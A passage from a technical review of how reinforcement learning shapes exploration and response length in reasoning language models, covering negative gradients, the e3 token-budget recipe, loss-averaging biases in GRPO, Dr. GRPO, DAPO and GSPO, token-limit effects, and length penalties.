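At the 8B size, GRPO and the three older entropy methods all raised accuracy but left pass@32 below that of the untrained model. EAPO raised both accuracy and pass@32. Its advantage was much smaller on Qwen3-4B, which had already learned to reason at length. Average accuracy there was 72.4% with EAPO and 70.4% with GRPO. The gains on base models may therefore overstate what EAPO would add to a modern reasoning model. EAPO's developers ran the comparison, so other groups need to confirm it.

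In November 2026, Matrenok and colleagues judged that no exploration mechanism was yet established for training language models after pretraining. They noted that entropy bonuses and random changes to the reward had brought limited or unreliable gains compared with methods designed for multiple attempts. The more structured methods use different proxies for novelty, and researchers have tested them in different settings. Song and colleagues used Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, Orney and colleagues used a Qwen3 base model, and Punjwani and Goldblum used Qwen3 models that had already learned from larger reasoning models. Comparing the reported gains therefore cannot establish whether an answer bonus, a set objective or a separate explorer works best.

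## How failed attempts lengthen the search within a response

A model can explore within a single response, as in the Countdown example. In *e3*, Setlur and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning teaches this search largely through failed responses. The penalty for a wrong answer also makes the model less likely to stop where it did, which leaves room for another try.

### How a penalty leads to another try

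A response ends when the model writes a special end token. If the answer is wrong, the negative gradient makes this token less likely along with the rest of the response, so other continuations become more likely. If the model already tends to write "Wait" and check its work, part of the freed probability goes to those continuations.

Suppose that after a wrong answer, a model stops with probability 0.7, writes "Wait" with probability 0.2 and adds some other remark with probability 0.1. An update with learning rate $\eta$ on a response with advantage $A$ changes the logit of each option $b$ by

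$$\Delta z_b=\eta A\,\bigl(\mathbf{1}[b=a]-\pi_b\bigr)$$

where $a$ is the option that the response took. The table shows one update with $A=-1$ and an unrealistically large $\eta$ of 0.5, for failed responses that differ only in this choice:

| What the failed response did | Stop | "Wait" | Other remark | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before the update) | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Stopped | 0.65 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.87 |
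| Wrote "Wait" | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.63 |
| Added another remark | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.65 |

Penalizing a failed response that stopped makes "Wait" more likely, as Setlur and colleagues describe, while penalizing one that continued with "Wait" makes it less likely. If every continuation failed, these effects would roughly cancel out on average. But if half of the responses with "Wait" reach the right answer and are not penalized, the average update from the remaining failures raises the logit of "Wait" by 0.04 and lowers that of stopping by 0.035. In this example, failures lengthen responses only because trying again sometimes works.

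The freed probability goes mostly to continuations the model already favours. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that each alternative's logit rises in proportion to its current probability, and criticises this because rare but valid continuations gain almost nothing. The same property helps search within a response if "Wait" is already a common alternative to stopping, but it would do little for a model that never checks its work.

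### How repeated tries add up

Setlur and colleagues describe the search with what they call the $p^k$ model. Let $p$ be the chance that one try fails and $k$ the largest number of tries in a response. If the tries are independent and the model always recognises a correct answer, its chance of success follows the pass@k formula, except that $p$ now stands for failure:

$$P(\text{success})=1-p^k$$

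The model stops at its first success or after $k$ tries, so if each try fails with probability $p$, the average number of tries is $(1-p^k)/(1-p)$. Without a limit on tries, the average would be $1/(1-p)$, which is 10 if each try succeeds 10% of the time and 2 if each succeeds half the time.

| Chance that one try succeeds | Success with one try | Success with up to ten tries | Average tries used, with a limit of ten |
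|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 65% | 6.5 |
| 30% | 30% | 97% | 3.2 |
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | 2.0 |

Training can therefore improve accuracy by getting the model to make more tries, which lengthens responses, or by improving its first guess, which shortens them. A model that at first gives up after one try, then learns to search, and finally learns to guess well would go from 1 try to 6.5 and back down to 2. A short response may come from a model that gives up early or from one that solves the problem quickly.

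In the Countdown runs in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, a correctly formatted answer earned a reward of 0.1, and a correct equation earned another 0.9. The 1.5B model often learned to earn only the 0.1 and stopped reasoning, which made its responses much shorter. In some runs it later began to reason again, and it learned to solve the puzzles only after that.

Extra tries help only if the model can tell which one worked. If it cannot, it has to pick one of its ten answers at random, and its accuracy stays at 10%. A model that judges its answers imperfectly gains less than one that judges them perfectly. Suppose the model judges each answer correctly 90% of the time and gives no answer if it accepts none. Of all its tries, it rightly accepts 9% (0.1 × 0.9) and wrongly accepts another 9% (0.9 × 0.1), so half of the answers it accepts are wrong. Ten tries then give 43%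 accuracy, compared with 65% under perfect judgment, and no number of tries can give more than 50%.

The verification–generation gap is how much better a model is at judging answers than at producing them, and it can change as the model learns. In *The Future of Facts* (2026), language models fine-tuned on invented facts could verify a fact before they could state it. The gap usually closed with more exposure, but in one model, Phi-4 Mini, it persisted throughout.

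### Countdown and multiplication

Countdown has a large gap because finding an equation takes a search, while checking it takes only a little arithmetic. Multiplying two five-digit numbers has a small gap because checking the whole product requires multiplying again or dividing. Setlur and colleagues trained versions of Llama-3.2-3B on each task with several token budgets.

On Countdown, accuracy and response length both rose as the budget grew from 512 to 2,048 tokens. On multiplication, accuracy improved between 1,024 and 2,048 tokens and then levelled off, and length fluctuated well below the limit. The two tasks differed more when the models had more tokens at test time than in training, which the paper calls extrapolation. The Countdown models kept solving more puzzles with 8 to 16 times their training budget, while the multiplication model gained at most two percentage points with 16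 times its training budget.

The researchers then taught the multiplication model the missing skill of checking intermediate steps by fine-tuning it on correct solutions from stronger models that did so. When they repeated the reinforcement learning, responses grew longer this time, and accuracy kept rising with larger test budgets, much as on Countdown.

This is good evidence that the starting model matters, but weaker evidence that verification is the reason. A model fine-tuned on solutions from stronger models can also learn to multiply better and write longer responses. Fine-tuning another copy on the same solutions with the checks removed would separate these effects. The measurements are also rough because the researchers identified checking steps by splitting responses at blank lines.

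Another experiment on Countdown compared exploration within a response and across attempts at the same total number of tries, such as 16 tries in one response or eight in each of two. As training went on, the single long response gained an increasing advantage. The model also became less likely to repeat the equation it had just tested, and its next try depended more on what it had already written.

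This violates the assumption that tries are independent, but in a way that makes success more likely. If a puzzle has ten equally likely candidates and one is correct, ten independent guesses include it 65% of the time, while ten different guesses always do.

### What happens without the negative gradient

To test the role of failures, Setlur and colleagues compared GRPO with GRPOMask, which sets the negative gradient to zero and learns only from correct responses. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that dividing each response's loss by its length can also favour long wrong responses, but both versions in this comparison gave every token the same weight.

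On Countdown, the number of tries and the response length levelled off under GRPOMask, token entropy collapsed, and accuracy was lower than under GRPO. The model trained with GRPO tested more distinct equations over the course of training, even when the count included only incorrect responses to puzzles that were still hard for it.

The results on competition mathematics were similar. Without negative gradients, the number of checking steps declined, and responses more often ended in a repeating string of tokens. On problems that the model QwQ-32B failed in all 32 attempts, doubling the test budget widened GRPO's lead over GRPOMask.

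Failures did not have this effect on every task. In ordinary multiplication, the number of checking steps and the accuracy were about the same with and without the negative gradient. After the fine-tuning on solutions with checks, both were much higher with the negative gradient. This fits the earlier example, in which penalising failures lengthens responses only if trying again sometimes succeeds.

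GRPOMask removes every effect of failures at once, so the comparison shows that the negative gradient matters in these runs, but not how much of its effect comes from the penalty on stopping and how much from the penalty on all the other tokens in a wrong response.

### A toy model whose length rises and falls

A small simulation isolates the mechanism. At each step, the policy chooses one of 100 actions, only one of which is correct, or an extra action that stops the attempt. Each choice depends only on the previous action. The policy earns a reward of 1 if it finds the correct action before it stops or reaches the 100-step limit. At the start, stopping is about 3,000 ($e^8$) times as likely as choosing the correct action.

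With the negative gradient, the average length rose from 15 to 45 as the policy learned not to stop. Longer attempts found the correct action more often. Once attempts found it regularly, the policy learned to take it immediately, so the reward jumped and the length fell. With the negative gradient masked, neither reward nor length improved.

Setlur and colleagues did not see the later drop in response length in their language models. They suggest that a direct route to the answer is much harder to find in real problems, and that language models are unlikely to return quickly to short responses because they use their earlier text.

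Response length can fall in real training, though not necessarily for the reason in the toy model. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the median length fell during reinforcement learning on Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B. Some early responses were long and repetitive and ran out of tokens before reaching an answer, so shorter responses may have helped these models finish.

Setlur and colleagues also proved a theorem about entropy in the toy setting. Suppose the policy's most likely action is wrong, and let $\pi_1$ be its probability. A small enough update with the negative gradient then raises the entropy of the policy's next choice with probability at least $\pi_1$. Without the negative gradient, entropy stays the same unless the policy samples the correct action.

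If the second most likely action has probability $\pi_2$ and is also above the dividing line $e^{-H}$, the increase is at least proportional to

$$(\pi_1-\pi_2)^2\,(1-\pi_1)$$

The paper's formal version multiplies this by the number of actions, but the step that introduces that factor has its inequality reversed.

The theorem matches the first failure in the table above, where penalising the likely choice to stop raises entropy from 0.80 to 0.87. It does not imply that entropy rises on average. If all three options fail, entropy rises in the 70% of samples where the model stops but falls by more in the other 30%, so the average after one update is almost unchanged, at just under 0.80.

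### Penalties that narrow the policy

Penalising an unlikely token can make the most likely token even more likely. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this the squeezing effect in *SPS* and consider it a cause of entropy collapse. In the last row of the table, for example, the failed response neither stopped nor wrote "Wait" at that point, yet penalising it raised the probability of stopping from 0.70 to 0.78 and lowered that of "Wait" from 0.20 to 0.17.

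YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization*, give a formula for when this happens. If the response took a token with probability $p_s$, the probability $p_i$ of any other token changes by approximately

$$\Delta p_i\approx\eta A\,p_i\,\bigl(C-p_s-p_i\bigr),\qquad C=\sum_j p_j^2$$

In the example, $C$ is 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54. If the model made another remark, the bracket for "Wait" is 0.54 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.24, so a negative advantage lowers the probability of "Wait". If the model stopped, the bracket is 0.54 − 0.1 − 0.7 = −0.26, so a negative advantage raises that probability. A penalty therefore encourages another try most reliably when the model was likely to stop and did.

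Huo and colleagues found that pass@128 on AIME 2025 did not rise steadily as they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO. Their remedy alternates reinforcement learning with training the model to imitate selected rollouts of its own, favoring unlikely ones. With this method, the 1.5B model reached 63.3% pass@128 on the mathematics benchmark BRUMO, 10 points higher than with GRPO. This is better evidence that the remedy works than that their explanation is right, because other causes of narrowing could produce the same plateau.

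YSS and colleagues tested this more directly by training SmolLM3-3B on one kind of token at a time. Penalising only likely tokens made the model's text increasingly random, and its reward collapsed. Penalising only unlikely tokens often improved the reward early, but the model later became confident and repetitive. Rewarding likely tokens in correct responses was stable but soon stopped improving the model.

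They conclude that training can work without learning from failed responses. Their method, Winner Advantage Policy Optimization (WAPO), computes advantages as GRPO does but updates only on responses whose advantage is positive. In tests on three model families with 3 to 4 billion parameters, WAPO matched or beat GRPO and two variants in accuracy and pass@k. Its lead was clearest where the other methods collapsed.

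Because WAPO is close to GRPOMask, this result seriously challenges the view that good training needs negative gradients, but it is weaker evidence against the claim that negative gradients lengthen the search. A model can reach the same accuracy at its usual token budget by guessing better, which in the $p^k$ model means lowering $p$ instead of raising $k$. Setlur and colleagues found some of the largest differences when they gave the models more tokens than in training.

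### Other experiments with correct or incorrect responses alone

Later work also finds that training on failed attempts lengthens responses, but it does not always find a benefit. In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) trained three models on correct responses alone, incorrect responses alone, or both. On a 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, training on correct responses alone steadily shortened the output and lowered entropy, while training on incorrect responses alone lengthened the output and kept entropy higher.

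However, the distilled model's reasoning deteriorated when it trained on only correct or only incorrect responses. Another model, Qwen3-8B-Base, learned to guess answers without reasoning when trained only on correct responses, and eventually wrote garbled text when trained only on incorrect ones. In a separate experiment on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Tang and colleagues got the best validation results by giving correct responses half the weight of incorrect ones.

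Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, found incorrect responses more useful. The table shows their results for a 1.5B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The last column averages four tests outside the training domain.

| Training on | AIME 2024, 32k tokens | AIME 2024, 8k tokens | Other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting model) | 28.8% | 19.2% | 41.3% |
| Correct and incorrect responses | 36.4% | 32.0% | 44.9% |
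| Incorrect responses only | 35.0% | 29.7% | 46.1% |
| Correct responses only | 34.0% | 30.3% | 44.1% |

The model that learned only from failures performed nearly as well as the one given standard training, and it did best on the other tests. Its performance also dropped the most of the three trained models when the token limit was cut to 8,000, as would be expected if its responses were longer. For a 7B model, training on correct responses alone lowered AIME accuracy from 55.3% to 49.2%, while training on incorrect responses alone left it at 54.9%.

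Extra length from failures can also be useless. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* found that when advantages were divided by the standard deviation, the negative gradient alone made responses longer early in training. Rewards at that stage were only 0 or 0.1, and the division made the advantages up to 20 times as large. The penalties made the end token so unlikely that the model kept writing after giving its answer. The reward stalled, and the 1.5B model finished with an average accuracy of 60%, compared with 85% without the division.

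In both this study and *e3*, the penalty on the end token makes responses longer, but the model writes different things instead of ending. Checking and trying again can earn more reward, unlike adding text after a final answer.

Some failed attempts may even shorten later responses, because the penalty also falls on their correct steps and can discourage careful reasoning. *Recycling Failures* (2026) exempts the correct opening of a failed response from the penalty and repairs the faulty ending. For most of training, this method produced substantially longer responses than GRPO. The repaired endings may explain some of the difference, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of exempting the opening.

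Penalties on failures also help keep entropy up in training on long documents, where correct and incorrect responses share many phrases. *QwenLong-L1.5* (2025) removed some negative gradients to stabilise this training. Entropy fell, and it fell faster when the developers removed the gradients for whole responses than for single tokens.

### Why more tries may not help

In the $p^k$ model, a failed try does no harm beyond the tokens it uses. But Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Re²* that a bad start can make the rest of a response less likely to succeed. They sampled 128 responses per problem from two models, and even among responses to the same problem, longer ones were correct less often.

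This correlation alone does not contradict the $p^k$ model. If the model stops once it succeeds and has up to ten tries, each with a 10% chance of success, every response that stops before the tenth try is correct, but only 10% of those that reach it are. Long responses are less often correct because the model continues only when it has not yet succeeded, but allowing more tries still raises overall accuracy.

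A second experiment is harder to explain that way. The researchers cut off incorrect responses at various points and had the model continue from there. For most of these responses, keeping just the first 20% of the text reduced accuracy well below that of a fresh start, where "well below" meant a relative drop of at least 25% or 75%, depending on the threshold. In the $p^k$ example, wasting two of ten tries reduces the chance of success only from 65% to 57%, a relative drop of about an eighth.

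Their remedy trains the model to restart. A response can give an answer, which earns 1 or 0 as usual, or choose to solve the problem again, which earns the estimated chance of success from a fresh start:

$$r_{\text{restart}}=P_c\,\frac{1-P_r^{R}}{1-P_r}$$

Here $P_c$ is the share of other continuations that are correct, $P_r$ is the share that restart, and $R$ is the number of restarts allowed. If $P_c$ is 0.4, $P_r$ is 0.2 and $R$ is 2, a restart has an expected reward of 0.48, so restarting is better than continuing any partial solution with less than a 48% chance of success. Training raised the share of responses that restart from 0.5% to over 30%, and it improved accuracy more than DAPO did for the same number of generated tokens.

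Many apparent new attempts in finished models also change nothing. *First Try Matters* (2025) divides responses at the first candidate answer. The text after that answer took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4% to 3.5%. Models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones. These figures leave out any search before the first candidate answer, where a model may discard most of its failed ideas.

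### Choosing a token budget

If the token budget is too small, the negative gradient discourages search. A response that reaches the limit counts as a failure, even if its line of search would have succeeded a thousand tokens later. Because the response has no end token, the penalty falls entirely on the reasoning, including every "Wait".

Setlur and colleagues sorted problems from a mathematics collection by how often a 32B reasoning model solved them, then tested budgets of 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens on the easy ones.

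- Training with 4,000 tokens gave the best accuracy at a test limit of 4,000, but the model gained nothing when the test limit rose from 8,000 to 32,000. It had learned to stop early.
- Training with 8,000 tokens gave the best results at larger test limits.
- Training with 16,000 tokens gave lower accuracy at 16,000 than the model trained with 8,000 reached there. The researchers attribute this to noisier gradients, since a single reward at the end has to guide many more choices.

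The difficulty of the training problems also matters. With a budget of 8,000 tokens, training on hard problems shortened responses, because many useful attempts didn't fit. A model trained only on easy problems did best on AIME 2025 with 32,000 test tokens, although AIME problems resemble the hard ones. When the test used the full mixture of problems and 8,000 tokens, training on the same mixture was better (58.9% against 54.3%). The best training data depended on whether the model would have extra tokens at test time.

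The researchers propose a rule for choosing the budget for a set of problems $D$. If $J(\pi;D,B)$ is the accuracy of the current policy with $B$ tokens, they pick the smallest $B$, above some reasonable minimum, for which

$$J(\pi;D,2B)\le\kappa\,J(\pi;D,B)$$

They set $\kappa$ to 1.2, so doubling the chosen budget would improve accuracy by no more than a fifth. For example, if a model solves 20% of the problems with 4,000 tokens, 30% with 8,000 and 33% with 16,000, the rule selects 8,000. Doubling the budget from 4,000 multiplies accuracy by 1.5, but doubling it again multiplies accuracy by only 1.1.

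### Raising difficulty and budget together

The full *e3* recipe starts with easy problems and a small token budget, then increases both the difficulty and the budget. On Countdown, the first stage used puzzles with three or four numbers and a budget of 256 tokens. For puzzles with seven numbers, the rule then selected a budget of 1,024 tokens. Training with that budget gave nearly the best accuracy with a test limit of 4,096. Increasing both difficulty and budget worked better than increasing the budget alone.

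Increasing only the difficulty caused a different problem, because too much exploration on easy problems can become a habit that hurts performance on hard ones. In another Countdown experiment, a model practised first on three-number puzzles with a budget of about 1,000 tokens, far more than they needed, and learned to make many shallow attempts. On six-number puzzles, which need five operations, it often abandoned an attempt after three operations. A model that had practised on the easy puzzles with a 256-token budget adapted better.

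For the final model, Setlur and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on easy mathematics problems with 8,000 tokens, then on medium and hard ones with 16,000. After the first stage, the model did well on the harder problems with up to 24,000 tokens, but they chose the smaller budget because of limited GPU memory. The table compares the result with the starting model on AIME 2025 and on the 2025 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT):

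| Model | AIME pass@1 | AIME pass@32 | HMMT pass@1 | HMMT pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.5% | 65.2% | 22.2% | 54.9% |
| e3-1.7B | 43.8% | 67.2% | 24.7% | 56.1% |

At the time, these were the best results for a model with fewer than 2 billion parameters. Accuracy continued to rise when the token limit at test time went from 16,000 to 32,000, twice the training budget. Most of the older open models tested gained very little over the same range.

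Setlur and colleagues interpret the higher pass@32 as evidence that the model discovered new solutions instead of only making known ones more likely. This evidence is weak, because a gain of two percentage points on the 30 AIME problems equals 0.6 of a problem, and the lead over the starting model shrank from 8.3 points at one attempt to 2.0 at 32. The results do show that accuracy can improve substantially without reducing pass@k up to 32 attempts.

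Making a model continue does not have the same effect as training it to search. One technique forces the model to continue by replacing the end token with "Wait". When Setlur and colleagues applied it two to eight times per response, it scaled much less well than their trained model.

*Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* reports a similar result on AIME 2024 with Qwen3-4B-Base. Its EAPO model reached 20.2% accuracy, averaging 5,300 tokens with no forced continuations. The best of the other methods peaked at 15.7% with about 6,200 tokens, and most of these methods lost accuracy as forced continuations lengthened their responses.

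The final *e3* runs also don't isolate the effect of the negative gradient, because they included a small entropy bonus and raised the upper clipping cap from the usual 0.2 to 0.5 in the first stage and 0.35 in the second. Either change can raise entropy by itself. Beyond a certain length, the base model's tendency to repeat earlier text still prevented further gains, and *e3* suggests adding an explicit exploration bonus to overcome this.

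## How loss averaging, token limits and length penalties change length

Response length can change during training even if the model explores just as much as before. It also depends on how developers average the loss over tokens, where they cut responses off and whether they penalize length. Longer responses to hard problems can also lead to longer responses to easy ones, because the same policy produces both.

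### Dividing by the length of each response

GRPO averages the contributions of a response's tokens. Suppose a group has four responses, two correct and two wrong, so the advantages are +1 and −1. In each pair, one response has 100 tokens and the other has 1,000. Each token in the short wrong response gets a weight of −1/100 = −0.01, and each token in the long one gets −0.001. GRPO therefore discourages each token in the long wrong response, including its end token, only a tenth as strongly as each token in the short one. For the correct responses, each token in the short one gets +0.01 and each token in the long one gets +0.001.

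The division has the same effect as dividing the advantage itself by length. A failure costs less if it is long, and a success earns more if it is short. Liu and colleagues identified this bias and removed it in Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which divides by a constant such as the token budget. DAPO divides by the total number of tokens in the group instead. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, use GRPO's and DAPO's averaging as the two baselines in a comparison of length penalties. The table applies all three rules to the two failures, leaving out the factor for group size that they share:

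| Method | Divides by | Weight per token, 100-token failure | Weight per token, 1,000-token failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | The response's own length | −0.01 | −0.001 |
| Dr. GRPO | A constant, here 1,000 | −0.001 | −0.001 |
| DAPO | The group's average length, here 550 | −0.0018 | −0.0018 |

DAPO's rule gives equal weight to every token in the responses to one problem, but it still gives less weight per token to a problem with long responses than to one with short responses.

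Liu and colleagues compared GRPO and Dr. GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B. At first, length and reward rose together in both runs. When reward began to level off, responses kept growing under GRPO but not under Dr. GRPO. On test problems, Dr. GRPO's wrong responses were substantially shorter than GRPO's. Dr. GRPO removes both length averaging and division by the standard deviation of the rewards, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of length averaging. Length and accuracy also rose together when GRPO was used on a Llama model with extra mathematics pretraining, and an observer could have mistaken this for the emergence of long reasoning.

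The same bias affects much work that used PPO. PPO's formula does not divide the loss by response length, but all five open-source implementations that Liu and colleagues checked did. Replications that used PPO to reproduce DeepSeek's growing responses were therefore also subject to the bias.

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, object that a longer response also has more terms in the sum, so dividing by length does not explain the preference on its own. The division is still a distortion, because under GRPO it gives every response the same total weight whatever its length, while the policy gradient formula gives a response of 1,000 tokens ten times the total weight of one with 100. Fatemi and colleagues reach the same conclusion about the direction of the length change because training makes the end token less likely after a failure and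 more likely after a success, an effect that would remain without the division.

Removing the division can also lengthen responses. In *Anti-Length Shift*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) averaged the loss over all tokens in a recipe designed for concise reasoning. Average length on AIME 2024 rose from 5,151 to 6,334 tokens, and accuracy fell from 52.2% to 49.5%. They explain that weighting every token equally gives long responses a larger total update, which reinforces long correct responses as well as discouraging long incorrect ones.

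### Growth without a single success

In PPO, most of the signal from the final reward goes to tokens near the end of the response. With a common setting, $\lambda=0.95$, the signal weakens by 5% with every token further back. Added up over a long response, it comes to about $1/(1-\lambda)=20$ times the final error $R$, the difference between the reward and the prediction just before it. Dividing by the length $T$ gives an average advantage of roughly

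$$\bar{A}\approx\frac{R}{(1-\lambda)\,T}$$

If $R$ is −0.5, the average is −0.01 for a failure of 1,000 tokens and −0.001 for one of 10,000.

Fatemi and colleagues tested this by training a 1.5B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on four olympiad problems that it never solved. Every response received a reward of −0.5, yet responses grew longer. This is good evidence that length can increase even when extra attempts never succeed. The researchers also note that the loss fell as length rose, and conclude that minimising the loss caused the growth. That correlation is weak evidence, because the formula makes the average loss shrink whenever responses get longer, whatever the cause.

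GRPO did the opposite on four unsolvable problems, shrinking responses to fewer than 80 tokens. All advantages were zero. Fatemi and colleagues suggest that only the penalty for drifting from the reference model was still active, and that this penalty is smaller for short responses.

### How clipping whole responses can shorten them

In the group of four, GRPO's length bias has no net effect on short or long responses. The short success gets +0.01 per token and the short failure gets −0.01, so their weights cancel, as do those of the two long responses. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* considers the bias minor in GRPO, where correct and wrong responses roughly balance, but serious in a related algorithm that upsets this balance.

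Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) measures how much the policy has changed on a whole response $y_i$ instead of on single tokens:

$$s_i=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}$$

The exponent makes $s_i$ the geometric mean of the token ratios and brings back the division by length. If $s_i$ crosses a clipping limit, all of the response's tokens drop out of the update. The experiments used limits of 0.998 and 1.0025, so wrong responses dropped out after a smaller change than correct ones did, and more of them dropped out. If both failures in the group of four drop out, the short success still gets +0.01 per token and the long one +0.001, and nothing offsets the preference for brevity.

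On the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, responses became steadily shorter under GSPO and longer under GRPO, with every other setting the same. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL in Name Only?* that responses grow mainly because training spreads one advantage evenly over all tokens and then scales it by length. GRPO and GSPO both do this, but only GRPO made responses longer, so even spreading alone cannot determine whether responses grow or shrink.

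The proposed correction, LUSPO, multiplies each response's loss by its length, which cancels the division:

| Model | GSPO length | LUSPO length | GSPO, AIME 2024 | LUSPO, AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 2,611 | 3,940 | 11.8% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 6,757 | 11,014 | 76.7% | 83.6% |

The paper attributes the higher accuracy to longer responses, which give the model more room to explore. Its vision-language experiments make that explanation less certain. When the researchers added harder mathematics problems to the training data, GSPO's responses grew instead of collapsing, but its average over six benchmarks stayed at 43.6%. LUSPO averaged 45.6% and 45.9% on the two datasets. Its correction seems to help even where length did not collapse, perhaps because it changes how much the policy learns from each response.

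### How long reasoning spreads to easy problems

Wu and colleagues selected problems that a model already solved in every rollout and followed them through training. Such problems give GRPO no signal, but responses to them still grew longer, in both the training and test sets. They call this length shift.

They attribute this to one policy having to answer both easy and hard problems. On hard problems, words such as "wait" and "however" often introduce a useful check or a new idea, so training makes them more likely. Because the policy uses the same parameters on easy problems, the words become more likely there too, and each one starts more unnecessary reasoning. During training, these words became more frequent on problems the model always solved, and increased even more on problems it solved less than 60% of the time.

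This evidence fits the explanation but does not prove it, because the words and the length could both increase for some other reason. Imitation training lengthened responses to solved problems too, so the effect is not specific to reinforcement learning. A more direct test would be to train one copy of the model without the hard problems.

Wu and colleagues' remedy provides some indirect support. Dynamic Outlier Truncation looks only at groups in which every response is correct. If $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths in a group, the method cuts off any response that is well beyond

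$$T=\mu+3\sigma$$

With a mean of 1,000 tokens and a standard deviation of 200, it would cut a response of 2,000 tokens at 1,600. The checker then scores the shortened text, which usually no longer contains an answer. In a group of 32, that one failure gets an advantage of −5.57 and each of the others +0.18. (In a group of ten or fewer, no response can be more than three standard deviations above the mean, so the method needs large groups.)

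The method penalises very long responses to solved problems, and it affected fewer than 0.5% of responses. Adding it to the same recipe shortened the average response on AIME 2024 by a quarter, from 6,879 tokens to 5,151, while accuracy went from 51.5% to 52.2%. One would expect this if the model's habits on solved problems carry over to difficult competition problems.

Cutting these responses also made entropy fall fast, and the words that introduce new lines of reasoning became almost deterministic. Wu and colleagues added KL-Cov to slow the fall in entropy. Without it, accuracy dropped to 47.9%.

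### Token limits as hidden penalties

Five sixths of the shortening in Wu and colleagues' experiment occurred without their new method, outlier truncation. Training without it cut the average response on AIME 2024 from the starting model's 15,498 tokens to 6,879. A likely reason is that the training runs had a limit of about 8,000 tokens, roughly half the starting model's average.

A token limit acts as a length penalty because a response that reaches it usually scores 0. Suppose that all eight responses to a problem would end in the correct answer, but two of them exceed the limit. The group would give no signal without the limit, but with it GRPO assigns an advantage of +0.58 to each of the six short responses and −1.73 to each of the two long ones. The update therefore strongly favours shorter responses, even though the reward has no length term.

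Some developers soften the token limit by deducting more from the reward as a response gets closer to the limit. In the LUSPO experiments on text, the deduction began at 28,672 tokens and reached 0.3 at the limit of 32,768.

*Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection* (2026) warns that models trained with a short token limit may become biased toward short outputs, whatever length reward the developers add. When a method combines a new penalty with a tighter limit, the limit may therefore account for most of the reported reduction in length.

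Truncation alone can greatly shorten responses. *DLER* (2025) uses it as the only length penalty and attributes the accuracy losses in earlier studies to poor optimisation rather than to truncation. An extension that sets shorter limits for easy questions and longer ones for hard questions reduced length by a further 15% for a 1.5B model and 11% for a 7B model.

Wu and colleagues' tests of the released DLER models support this only in part. On AIME 2024, the 1.5B model used 3,354 tokens instead of 15,498, and its accuracy rose from 30.0% to 35.8%. The 7B model shortened its responses similarly, but its accuracy fell from 55.1% to 50.6%.

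### Tightening and relaxing the limit in turn

Wen, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *SIRI*, repeatedly tighten and relax the token limit during one training run. Their starting point was DeepScaleR, an earlier 1.5B model whose developers trained it first with a limit of 8,000 tokens and later with 16,000. In the first stage, its responses became much shorter while its accuracy improved. Wen and colleagues reasoned that further rounds might remove the redundant text that returns when the limit is relaxed. Their limit at training step $t$ is

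$$L(t)=12{,}288+4{,}096\,\cos\left(\frac{2\pi t}{640}\right)$$

The token limit fell smoothly from 16,384 to 8,192 over 320 steps, then returned to 16,384 over the next 320. Response length followed with a delay of 100 to 200 steps. Shorter cycles of 320 and 480 steps made accuracy fall sharply while the limit was low, apparently because the model had too little time to adapt.

The table shows results on AIME 2024 for two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The two-stage run used DeepScaleR's schedule but SIRI's clipping.

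| Training | 1.5B accuracy | 1.5B tokens | 7B accuracy | 7B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 12,333 | 53.5% | 10,306 |
| Two stages (8K, then 16K) | 42.8% | 10,453 | 57.6% | 9,983 |
| SIRI, after the third tight phase | 40.4% | 7,093 | 56.1% | 6,122 |
| SIRI, after the third relaxed phase | 43.6% | 10,049 | 57.1% | 8,585 |

The main benefit is efficiency. After the tight phase, the 7B model nearly matched the accuracy of the two-stage run with 39% fewer tokens. The evidence for higher peak accuracy is mixed. On AIME 2024, the relaxed SIRI models were within a point of the two-stage run, a difference of less than one problem in 30. On AIME 2025, the 7B model led more clearly, 45.4% to 40.8%.

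Wen and colleagues describe a variant of the schedule that pauses at both limits as exploration at the maximum and exploitation at the minimum. Their measurements partly fit this description. The word "wait" became rarer when the limit was tight and more common when it was relaxed, while "alternatively", which introduces a different approach, hardly changed in frequency. The schedule therefore seems to have affected how often the model rechecked its work more than how often it looked for another method.

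Entropy also fell in tight phases and rose in relaxed ones without collapsing. But it rose and fell similarly in the two-stage run while the limit stayed at 16,000 tokens, so the changing limit may not be the cause. Neither entropy nor pass@1 shows whether the model learned to produce solutions in the relaxed phases that it could not produce before.

### Penalties that depend on success

An ordinary reward treats a correct answer of 50 tokens and one of 2,000 tokens alike, as *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) points out, and adding length to the reward remains the most widely used remedy. The simplest version subtracts a fixed amount per token. This discourages long reasoning on hard problems too, where the model may need it. ALP, one of the penalties that Nohara and colleagues compare, therefore scales the charge by the model's accuracy on each problem:

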